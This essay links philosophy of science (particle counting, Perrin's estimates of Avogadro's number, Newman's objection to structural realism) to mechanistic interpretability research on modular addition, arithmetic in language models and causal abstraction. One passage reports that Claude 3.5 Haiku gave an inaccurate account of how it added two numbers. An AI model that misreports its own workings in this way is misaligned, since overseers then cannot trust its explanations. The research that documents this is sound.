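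The glow of hot objects provides a test. If particles of light are independent and countable like balls, the spectrum of the glow should follow a formula that Wilhelm Wien proposed in 1896. In 1924 Satyendra Nath Bose used the other way of counting to derive Max Planck's formula of 1900. At the frequency where one particle of light carries an energy of kT, Planck's formula gives 58% more radiation than Wien's. Physicists in Berlin had found in 1900 that Wien's formula gives too little radiation at long wavelengths and that Planck's fits. Nobody had yet proposed particles of light in the modern sense, so the experimenters can't have assumed either way of counting them.

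Counting also affects entropy, which in Boltzmann's account is k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements. If a partition separates a mole of one gas from a mole of another at the same temperature and pressure, removing it gives every molecule twice as many places to be. With N molecules of each gas, the number of arrangements doubles for each of the 2N molecules, so the entropy rises by 2Nk ln 2, or 11.5 joules per kelvin. This result is correct, and separating the gases again takes work.

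If both sides contain the same gas, counting the molecules as balls gives the same 11.5 joules per kelvin. But nothing measurable has changed, and sliding the partition back in restores the original state without any work to separate the molecules.

The false increase disappears if swapping identical molecules doesn't count as a new arrangement. The number of arrangements must then be divided by the number of ways to order the molecules, which is N! for each side before the partition comes out and (2N)! for the whole box afterwards. With ten molecules on each side, the number of arrangements for balls grows by a factor of 1,048,576, but the corrected number grows by a factor of only 5.7. This small increase remains because the molecules no longer have to be split ten and ten. For a mole on each side, the entropy rises by about 4 × 10⁻²² joules per kelvin, far too little to measure.

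Measuring the pressure could not have revealed the mistake, because pressure depends on how the number of arrangements changes with volume, and dividing by N! does not affect that.

The entropy of mixing is weaker evidence for the quantum picture than the glow of hot objects is. Gibbs discussed the puzzle in the 1870s, and his classical theory of 1902 already used the corrected count. Some physicists still argue that the correction needs no quantum theory, because entropy depends on which differences between molecules an experimenter can use.

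### Refusing to believe in atoms

People can also be too cautious about an interpretation. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach and Duhem both accepted equations that atoms explained, but Mach treated atoms as a convenient way to organise observations, and Duhem, who objected more strongly to models, wanted a physics without them.

Their caution was defensible in the 1890s. The theory of gases still predicted the wrong heat capacities, and its successes didn't require anyone to know how many molecules there were. In pV = NkT, for example, measurements of pressure, volume and temperature give only the product Nk, so doubling the number of molecules and halving k would fit the measurements equally well.

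Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, offered a good test of whether atoms are real or only a convenient fiction. If matter consists of atoms, this number is definite, and every sound method of finding it must give the same answer. There is no reason to expect such agreement if atoms are a fiction.

From 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin made one such estimate with tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, suspended in water. According to the theory, collisions with water molecules should give the grains the same average energy of motion as gas molecules at that temperature. The grains should therefore thin out with height as the atmosphere does, but much faster because they are heavier than gas molecules. Perrin counted them through a microscope at different heights. In one set of measurements, their number fell by roughly half every 30 micrometres.

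At room temperature, oxygen would thin out by half over a height of about 5.4 kilometres. This is 180 million times the distance for the grains, so a grain should be 180 million times as heavy as an oxygen molecule. After subtracting the mass of the water it displaced, each grain had a mass of about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, so an oxygen molecule has a mass of about 4.6 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. A mole of oxygen has a mass of 0.032 kilograms and therefore contains about 6.9 × 10²³ molecules. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

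Radioactivity gave another estimate. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted the alpha particles that radium gives off, each of which becomes a helium atom. One gram of radium, together with its short-lived decay products, emits about 136 billion of them per second, or 4.3 × 10¹⁸ in a year. Rutherford and Bertram Boltwood collected the helium and found that a gram produces about 156 cubic millimetres of it a year, which is about 7 millionths of a mole. Dividing the number of atoms by the number of moles gives 6.2 × 10²³ atoms per mole.

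Perrin collected more than a dozen estimates, including some from the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and the spectrum of hot objects. They ranged from about 6 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³. The agreement was strong evidence because the methods were very unlikely to share one mistake. Perrin's calculation from the grains would have been wrong if their average energy differed from that of gas molecules, but counting alpha particles required no assumption about heat. Repeating the grain experiment many times would have made its result more precise without ruling out that error.

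The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, a prominent opponent of atoms, changed his mind in 1908. Mach and Duhem, who both died in 1916, apparently never did. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has since defended a similar caution. He argues that Perrin's achievement was to tie the theory's quantities to measurements, which a good theory needs whether or not its unobservable objects exist. This fairly describes much of what Perrin did, but it doesn't explain why such different methods agreed.

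### How much a calculus says by itself

The philosopher John Worrall proposed in 1989 that science keeps structure when its theories change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he wanted to do justice to two arguments. One is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true, and the other is that scientists have abandoned many successful theories. His main example was Fresnel, who he thought was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, which Fresnel's formulas express.

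Keeping an equation doesn't prove much by itself, since physicists may keep one simply because it is useful. Stemeroff (2022) argues that the survival of structure has to show that the old and new theories represent the same reality in some sense. Otherwise an opponent could call the survival what the philosopher Stathis Psillos termed "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice".

Carnot's engine is a difficult case for Worrall. The rule that efficiency depends only on the temperatures survived, but "heat in equals heat out" was also an equation, and it was abandoned. The way of counting arrangements changed too, while the claim that atoms exist, which sounds much more like an interpretation, survived. It would be safer to say that science keeps some of its structure and some of its interpretations, and that experiments determine which.

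The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman raised an older and deeper objection in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He was replying to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which held that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman began by defining two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired off so that a relation holds between members of one exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners. For example, if you draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group's network of acquaintances.

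Newman used the idea to explain what it means to say that matter consists of atoms. A map of the London Underground shows each station as a dot, and a separate plan shows the passages inside the station. A system is "atomic" in his sense if one can describe it well in these two stages. He thought matter is atomic, and that the evidence for this had survived quantum theory.

Knowing only the structure of a relation is almost worthless. If somebody says that there is a relation among a coin, a key, a spoon and a postage stamp with the structure of a ring, in which each object is related to exactly two others, the claim is bound to be true. This is because we can define a relation that holds between coin and key, key and spoon, spoon and stamp, and stamp and coin, and between no other pairs. We can also define one with the structure of a star, in which one object is related to the other three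 and they are not related to one another. Four objects form six pairs, and each pair can be in the relation or out of it, so there are 2⁶, or 64, such relations, which include every possible pattern of links among the four objects.

The announcement could be false only if the number of objects were wrong. The same holds for any collection and any structure, so someone who says that *some* relation in the unseen world has a given structure is saying only that the world contains enough things.

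Newman answered the objection that a list of pairs isn't a real relation by pointing out that real ones are easy to find. Among the four objects, "one is metal and the other is paper" is a genuine relation, and it forms a star with the stamp at the centre. Newman's own example used the letters a, α, β and γ, with the relation of belonging to different alphabets. He also rejected the demand that the relation be *important*. If we know only which things the relations connect, he argued, we cannot compare their importance, and it would be absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world.

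Newman suggested that we must know at least one relation directly, such as being close together in space and time. But he saw that if we can know one thing about the world besides its structure, it is hard to say why we can't know others. Russell answered in a letter of 24 April 1928 that he hadn't really meant that we know nothing but structure. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text, so how Russell understood the objection is still in dispute.

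Votsis says in *Is Structure Not Enough* that the paper then went almost unnoticed until 1985. That year Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, revived the objection and turned it against a more careful version of the view. In this version, the observable terms keep their ordinary meanings, and the claim is only that there are *some* unobserved quantities that make the theory's formulas true. This claim is no longer trivial, since it implies that the theory's predictions about observable things are correct. But Demopoulos and Friedman argued that it adds nothing about the unobserved world except, again, how many things that world contains. Some structural realists accept this and think that correct predictions are enough, but this seems to give up most of what made the view a form of realism.

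A scientist can avoid the problem by specifying which relation she means before checking whether it has the right structure. The claim that something in light obeys Fresnel's formulas is hard to refute, but the claim that the electric field obeys them could easily have been false, because electric fields also push on charges, and physicists can measure that push without using the formulas for reflection. The same precaution matters in research on neural networks, where researchers can match almost any algorithm to almost any network if they may pair activations with the algorithm's variables however they like.

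## A worked case: networks said to add like a clock

Addition modulo a number is ordinary addition that starts again from zero on reaching that number, as the hours do on a clock. Eight plus six is 14, which is 2 modulo 12, so a six-hour meeting that starts at 8 o'clock ends at 2. Small neural networks can learn to add this way without mistakes, and researchers have used the clock as a model to explain how they do it. Because the explanation included exact formulas, other researchers could derive further predictions about the networks, and they have since revised the explanation more than once.

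### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. For a long time the network got only its training examples right, then quite suddenly began to answer the other pairs correctly too. Researchers call this kind of late improvement grokking.

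The network was a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. Its attention layer mixed information from the different inputs in proportions calculated from those inputs. Next came an ordinary layer of 512 units, called neurons, which replaced negative results with zero. The network then gave every possible answer a score, called a *logit*, and output the answer with the highest logit.

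Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings place the numbers on circles. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w is the angle from each number to the next (30° on a clock face). They proposed that the network then adds in three steps:

1. It represents a by the position (cos wa, sin wa), and b by (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It finds the position of a + b from two standard formulas:
 cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
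 sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which equals cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.

For 8 + 6 on a clock face, the angles are 240° and 180°. The first has a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and the second has a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The formulas give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the position of 2 o'clock. In the last step, 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each get a score of 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets a score of −1.

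If all 113 numbers sat on one circle, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish them reliably. The network mainly used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On one circle, each number is 14 places further round than the number before, and an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998. On another, where the step is 35 places, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong answer scores 1.4.

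The evidence for these formulas was strong. Terms of the form cos w(a + b − c) for just those five circles accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one circle's terms from the logits greatly increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five circles' terms lowered the loss by 70%, as if the rest had been noise.

In this case, the calculus is the trigonometry, and the interpretation is that the network adds by turning through one angle and then the other. Parts of the clock plainly don't carry over, since nothing in the network moves, and on the circle with a step of 14 the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105. The second step is doubtful. The formulas there multiply a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b, but a network might produce very similar logits without multiplying them.

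### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that appear to do that. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one with one whose attention they fixed to mix the two inputs equally. This fixed attention can only add the embeddings. The layers after it multiply numbers by fixed weights, never by each other, so this network had no obvious way to carry out the clock's second step. It still learned the task, and its embeddings still formed circles.

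Zhong and colleagues proposed that the network uses the midpoint between the two positions. On a clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and so does the midpoint between 9 and 5. The midpoint between 12 and 2 lies towards 1 o'clock, directly opposite. All these pairs add up to 2 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each of the other answers has its own line. If we cut the face into 24 slices like a pizza, so that each line runs down the middle of two opposite slices, the slice that contains the midpoint gives the answer.

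The formula for the midpoint follows from the rules for adding two cosines or two sines:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets is a direction, which depends on the sum of the inputs. The factor in front is the distance from the centre, which depends on their difference. To get the answer from the direction, the network has to double the angle, which turns both 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock into 2 o'clock. It can do this without multiplying one input by another, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. Neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and adding the two gives |x|.

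For 8 + 6 the midpoint is at (−0.75, −0.43). The difference of the absolute values is 0.32, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61. Together these point to an angle of about 63°, close enough to the 60° of 2 o'clock. (Trained networks use more neurons and a better approximation.)

Doubling the angle leaves the distance from the centre unchanged, so the logit for an answer c is roughly

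|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

This is the clock's formula with an extra factor. On the clock, 7 + 7, 8 + 6, 9 + 5 and 10 + 4 all equal 2, but the factor is 1 for the first sum, 0.87 for the second, 0.5 for the third and zero for the last. It is zero for 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the face. The midpoint of 11 and 5, which add up to 4, is also the centre. Since the centre lies on every line, it doesn't identify the answer.

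When an odd number of points, such as 59, are evenly spaced around a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. On one of the network's circles, two numbers that differ by 26 are 177° apart, so the factor is 0.03. On two other circles they are only 116° and 140° apart, with factors of 0.53 and 0.34. A network with several circles can therefore add correctly even though each circle fails for some pairs.

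Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the methods apart. *Gradient symmetry* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. In a product such as 3 × 5, raising the 3 by 0.1 adds 0.5, but raising the 5 by 0.1 adds 0.3. In a sum, the two changes have the same effect. A clock multiplies the inputs, so its gradients should differ, while a pizza's should match. *Distance irrelevance* compares how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b with how much it varies among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the logit, as in a pizza, and near 1 if the difference doesn't matter.

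| Measure | Expected of a clock | Expected of a pizza | Ordinary attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | Well below 100% | Close to 100% | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The network with uniform attention, which the paper calls Model A, is therefore the pizza. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels, but the results leave no doubt.)

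Zhong and colleagues had noticed both differences before they proposed the pizza method, so neither was a fresh test of it. They also restricted Model A to one circle at a time and fitted both formulas to all its logits. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like a success. But the formulas differ only by the extra factor, and even if the pizza formula held exactly, the two formulas' scores would correlate at 0.90. With a single circle, Model A's accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza method implies, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

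The design of a network doesn't determine which method it learns. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, strong attention generally led to clocks and weak attention to pizzas, but the point of change depended on the network's width. One very wide network with ordinary attention counted as a pizza on both measures. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had embeddings that counted as circular.

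The revised account keeps the circles and the term cos w(a + b − c), but in at least some networks nothing corresponds to the turning of a hand. As with the closed watch, checking the answers could not have revealed this, because both networks add correctly, but checking the sizes of the logits could.

### One method or several

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single method, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem lets us replace addition modulo 12 with separate additions modulo 3 and modulo 4. Suppose we want to add 8 and 6. Modulo 3, they become 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Modulo 4, they become 0 and 2, which also add up to 2. The first result narrows the answer to 2, 5, 8 or 11 and the second to 2, 6 or 10, so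 the answer is 2.

A prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors to work with. McCracken and colleagues proposed that networks use an approximate version, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on it. Each circle puts different numbers close together, so a few circles are enough to single out one answer. By their theorem, for a modulus of 59, five randomly chosen circles give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. Nine circles are enough for the same guarantee when the modulus is a hundred times larger.

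The theory assumes that each neuron in the first layer after the embeddings or attention is "simple", meaning that before it replaces negative values with zero, it receives a wave that depends on a plus a wave of the same frequency that depends on b, with no product of the two. McCracken and colleagues tested this in networks with one to four layers, including transformers with both kinds of attention and networks without attention. Simple waves fitted the first layer very well. In many settings, the researchers could replace the neurons with their fitted formulas without losing accuracy, although the deeper layers of transformers needed additional terms that depend on a + b. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. Networks trained to add modulo 66, which does have factors, favoured circles that fit those factors exactly.

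This unification is looser than it may sound. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template and accept that quite different clock and pizza circuits could fill it in. Part of the result also follows almost automatically from the assumption, because a neuron that receives a wave must be active along some arc of a circle, and the numbers on an arc are close together. The more informative findings are that the waves fit so well and that the number of circles grows so slowly, since both could easily have turned out otherwise.

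Largely the same group made a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025). They examined what reaches the first layer of neurons after attention, where the two methods should differ most. In Zhong and colleagues' description, a clock's attention outputs the position of a + b, so the outputs for all input pairs form a circle, while a pizza's attention outputs midpoints, which fill a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and found the same disc in both. For each group of neurons that shared a circle, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance. In hundreds of networks they trained themselves, neurons under both kinds of attention also responded to similar pairs of inputs, most strongly when a and b were close together.

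A formula explains why simple neurons lead to a disc. If the waves for a and b have the same starting angle, s, their sum is

cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + s) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + s)

The factor that depends on a − b identifies a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that simple neurons form a disc if the starting angles for a and b always match. If the angles are independent, the neurons form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which a and b have separate positions. They found the torus in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Neither case can produce a clock's circle, and they conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

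The assumption nearly rules out a clock from the start, because a clock needs a product of something that depends on a and something that depends on b, and a simple neuron receives only a sum of such terms. The claim therefore depends on how well simple waves describe real networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in an appendix that with ordinary attention, some neurons also receive a term that depends on a + b. They recalculated gradient symmetry over every combination of inputs and answer, and the two kinds of attention still differed strongly on average, although neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures could always tell them apart. All of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' networks added modulo 59.

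A pure clock, in which attention alone works out the position of the sum, therefore seems likely to be rare or absent in networks like these. The two kinds of network probably differ in degree. The evidence counts against Zhong and colleagues' more specific reading of step 2, but it doesn't refute the formulas of Nanda and colleagues, who had left room for the neurons to do part of the multiplication. Neurons that receive only midpoints can still produce cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), apart from the pizza's extra factor, by replacing negative values with zero.

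Researchers were still describing these networks in several ways in 2026. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the analysis to multiplication, presents addition as a composition of rotations and mentions both the pizza and the unified account. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, ask why a circle forms. To keep 97 numbers as far apart as possible, a network would need 96 dimensions. Tan and colleagues calculate that this arrangement reduces the error only slightly more than a circle does, but incurs a much larger penalty when training penalises large weights. In their account, the output weights settle into a circle first and then pull the embeddings into the same plane. If this account is right, a circle is evidence about the task and the training, but little evidence about which method the network uses to add.

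### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, not by training on a single kind of sum. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the total at roughly 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

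The school method and the parallel paths give the same answer, so the calculus of addition can't show which one the model uses. The model's reply gave a false interpretation of its own workings, presumably learned from explanations that people wrote. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models generally produce their outputs through several parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. If so, it may be a mistake to look for a single method by which such a model adds.

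In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) applied the clock model to three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They found that the activations for a number resemble a helix, a curve that circles as it moves along a line. This helix combines one line with four circles, on which the numbers repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats after 10, the number 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Adding these positions around the circle gives 5, the last digit of 95.

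To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum, copied its activations for the first number into a run on a different sum, and measured how much this raised the logit of the first sum's answer. At the most effective layer, the real activations raised it by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21, those rebuilt from a general statistical summary of the same size by 6.13, and those rebuilt from a polynomial by 3.09. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including integer division.

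Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum a + b at the end of the prompt, and took it as compelling evidence that all three models use the clock method. That doesn't follow, because the pizza method also ends with the position of a + b on a circle. The helix shows what the models have computed by that point, but how they computed it has to be studied separately, which Kantamneni and Tegmark did in detail only for GPT-J.

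A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that Llama 3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. Llama does the same with weekdays and the hours of the day. Because language models represent the months as a circle of twelve, a reader could wrongly expect the model to find the answer by turning halfway round the circle.

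The researchers' main evidence came from moving activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from the question about August into an ordinary addition, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying in this direction gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never gave a month. The model also kept 3 and 15 apart at this stage, though both lead to March and would be the same point on a dial with twelve positions.

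The model uses circles for the sum that repeat after numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic, but none that repeats after 12. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the circle of months for the answer at the layer where the model works out the sum, and it appeared only several layers later.

About 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, 28 in all, do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy at ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Neurons in Llama multiply two weighted sums, so they can do the multiplication that a clock needs. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 took one factor from the starting point and the other from the number of steps to add. That fits a clock better than a pizza, though Feucht and colleagues didn't set out to compare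 the two, and they warn that other models may work differently.

Someone who knew only that the months form a circle and that the model usually gets the right month could have concluded that it adds modulo 12. Both facts and the calculus are correct, but this model adds in tens. This helps explain some of its mistakes. For example, it gave the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October. But copying its activations from questions it had answered wrongly into an ordinary addition produced the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of tests. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns a total into a month. It might subtract 12 as often as necessary, or its weights might store the fact that 14 goes with February.

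## Checking that a network runs the algorithm attributed to it

Llama 3.1-8B usually names the right month without adding modulo 12, so a network's ordinary answers can't show which algorithm it runs. A researcher can get better evidence by training the network on a new task that should be easy if it runs the algorithm, or by changing its activations and checking whether its output changes as the algorithm implies.

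### Orbits without Newton's law

There are at least two ways to predict where a planet will go next. Someone who follows Kepler fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and predicts that it will continue along that ellipse. Someone who follows Newton calculates the sun's pull from the planet's distance and works out how that pull bends the planet's path.

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units that make its acceleration 1, and an astronomer records its position every 0.2 units of time. It is now at (1, 0) and was last at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity it would repeat its last step and reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun pulls it back by about 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, so it reaches (0.980, 0.199). Moving the planet another 0.2 radians around the circle gives the same point to three decimal places.

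In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets in many solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on the planet. How a learner generalizes from a few examples depends on what it has already learned. If the network already computed forces in order to predict positions, a few examples should have been enough to teach it to output them.

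The forces the network predicted were wrong. Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law of gravity these forces implied. The search produced nonsensical laws that differed between slices of the data. Networks trained on the board game Othello did poorly on a related test. They tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, even if the pieces were arranged differently.

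Part of the trouble with the orbits came from how the network received its data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own embedding. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated embeddings, and even after training, the best linear readout of position from the embeddings explained only 86% of the variance. A network without accurate positions can't work out the distances it needs to apply Newton's law.

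Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. These networks fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited the networks to the most recent positions, the networks developed internal representations of the gravitational force. This may be because, as in the example above, Newton's calculation needs only the last two positions, while determining an ellipse around a sun whose position is known takes at least three. Both kinds of network can predict orbits well, so a researcher who saw only the predictions could easily attribute the wrong method to either.

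### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Further training is an indirect test, because a network might calculate forces in a form that a few new examples don't reveal. Researchers can also intervene on the calculation. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Psychologists have a task that makes a good example. They show a person or an animal two pairs of objects and ask whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or neither does. Two circles and two squares get the answer "yes", while two circles and a square with a star get "no". The test for a network goes as follows:

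1. Write the algorithm as variables joined by arrows. Here one variable, B1, records whether the first pair matches, and another, B2, whether the second pair does. Arrows lead from each pair to its variable, and from B1 and B2 to the answer, which is "yes" if they are equal.
2. Choose an alignment map, which says what part of the network's activations plays the part of B1.
3. Run the network on one input, but replace that part of its activations with the values from a second input. This is an *interchange intervention*.
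4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the answers.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network and the algorithm agree.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a small hand-built network, in which 0 and 1 stand for two kinds of object. The four neurons in the first layer calculate the first object minus the second, the second minus the first, the third minus the fourth, and the fourth minus the third, and replace negative results with zero. The outputs of the first two neurons add up to p, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The outputs of the other two add up to q, which does the same for the second pair. The second layer calculates p − q, q − p, p and q, again replacing negative results with zero. The network's output is the sum of the first two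 results minus 0.99 times the sum of the last two, or zero if that is negative. An output of zero means "yes".

B1 corresponds to the first two neurons of the first layer. The table shows one swap.

| Input | First layer | Second layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| 0, 1 and 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| First input, with B1 from the second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

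After the swap, the algorithm has "different" for both pairs and answers "yes". The network also answers "yes", although it answered "no" to each of the original inputs.

There are 16 possible inputs, so a researcher can make 256 such swaps, and this network's answer matches the algorithm's every time. The baseline for comparison is 128 matches, which is what swapping a part with no effect on the answer would give, because B1 is the same in both inputs half the time. Pairing B1 with the first neuron alone gives 176 matches, or 69%, so a partly correct alignment can score well above that baseline.

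Swapping can also rule out an algorithm that always gives the right answers. With only two kinds of object, comparing the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then checking whether the two results are equal, gives the correct answer for all 16 inputs. But the hand-built network can't be using this algorithm, because the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set every neuron in its first layer to zero, although the first and third objects match in one input and differ in the other. Since the first layer loses this difference, no swap at that layer or later can carry it over.

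In trained networks, a variable usually shares its neurons with other variables. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier studied a network trained on the two-pairs task and found no set of neurons that served as B1 and B2, but they found both variables after rotating the activations, which means describing them by mixtures of neurons. For example, suppose a variable is the sum of two neurons' activations, which are 3 and 1 for one input and 6 and 0 for another. Replacing the first sum, 4, with the second, 6, while keeping the first difference, 2, sets the neurons to 4 and 2, so neither neuron has the value it had for either input.

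Researchers can look for the right rotation using distributed alignment search, in which a computer adjusts the rotation step by step to make the network and the algorithm agree as often as possible after swaps. They then measure how often the two agree on swaps that were not used in the search.

### Why any algorithm can fit any network

A rotation is a simple kind of alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Another is that suitable activations at any layer can produce any possible answer. The network must also have room for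 the algorithm's variables, and the inputs must be countable, as finite texts are.

The proof builds a lookup table into the alignment map. If the inputs are numbered, the map can relabel the activations for input 5 as (5, 5) and those for input 12 as (12, 12). The first slot stands for the variable, and the second holds everything else. Swapping the variable from input 12 into a run on input 5 gives (12, 5), a combination that no input produces by itself. The map must turn this combination back into activations before the network can continue, and the choice of activations is free. The table contains the algorithm's answer for that swap, and the map supplies activations that make the network give the same answer. There are infinitely many such activations, so the map can use different ones for each combination and stay reversible.

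The agreement is then perfect, but only because the map itself contains the algorithm. The theorem does not apply to the hand-built network above, because that network's first layer gives some different inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues show that, without rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly give every input different activations.

This result resembles Newman's objection that some relation with a given structure can always be found. Geiger and colleagues compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) that the claim that a physical system runs a program becomes trivial if the standards are loose enough.

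The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps by training small reversible neural networks. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights and sentences such as "Ann and Bob were in the kitchen. Bob gave the cup to", which should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm records in a single variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

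In models whose weights were still random, the maps reached 100% agreement at every size. These models can't do the task at all, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the same freedom to choose activations after a swap probably explains the agreement. On the two-pairs task, the most complex map reached more than 80% agreement in random networks.

Complex maps also removed evidence about where a network represents the variables. With rotations, agreement on the two-pairs task dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network represents the two comparisons mainly in earlier layers, but agreement was nearly perfect in all three layers with complex maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states more generally that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. To show that, a researcher needs an alignment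 that assigns each variable its own block of the network.

### Which alignment maps to allow

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, agreement under linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A good measure should track learning in this way, so Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust this one. But they could not justify it formally, and agreement under linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy.

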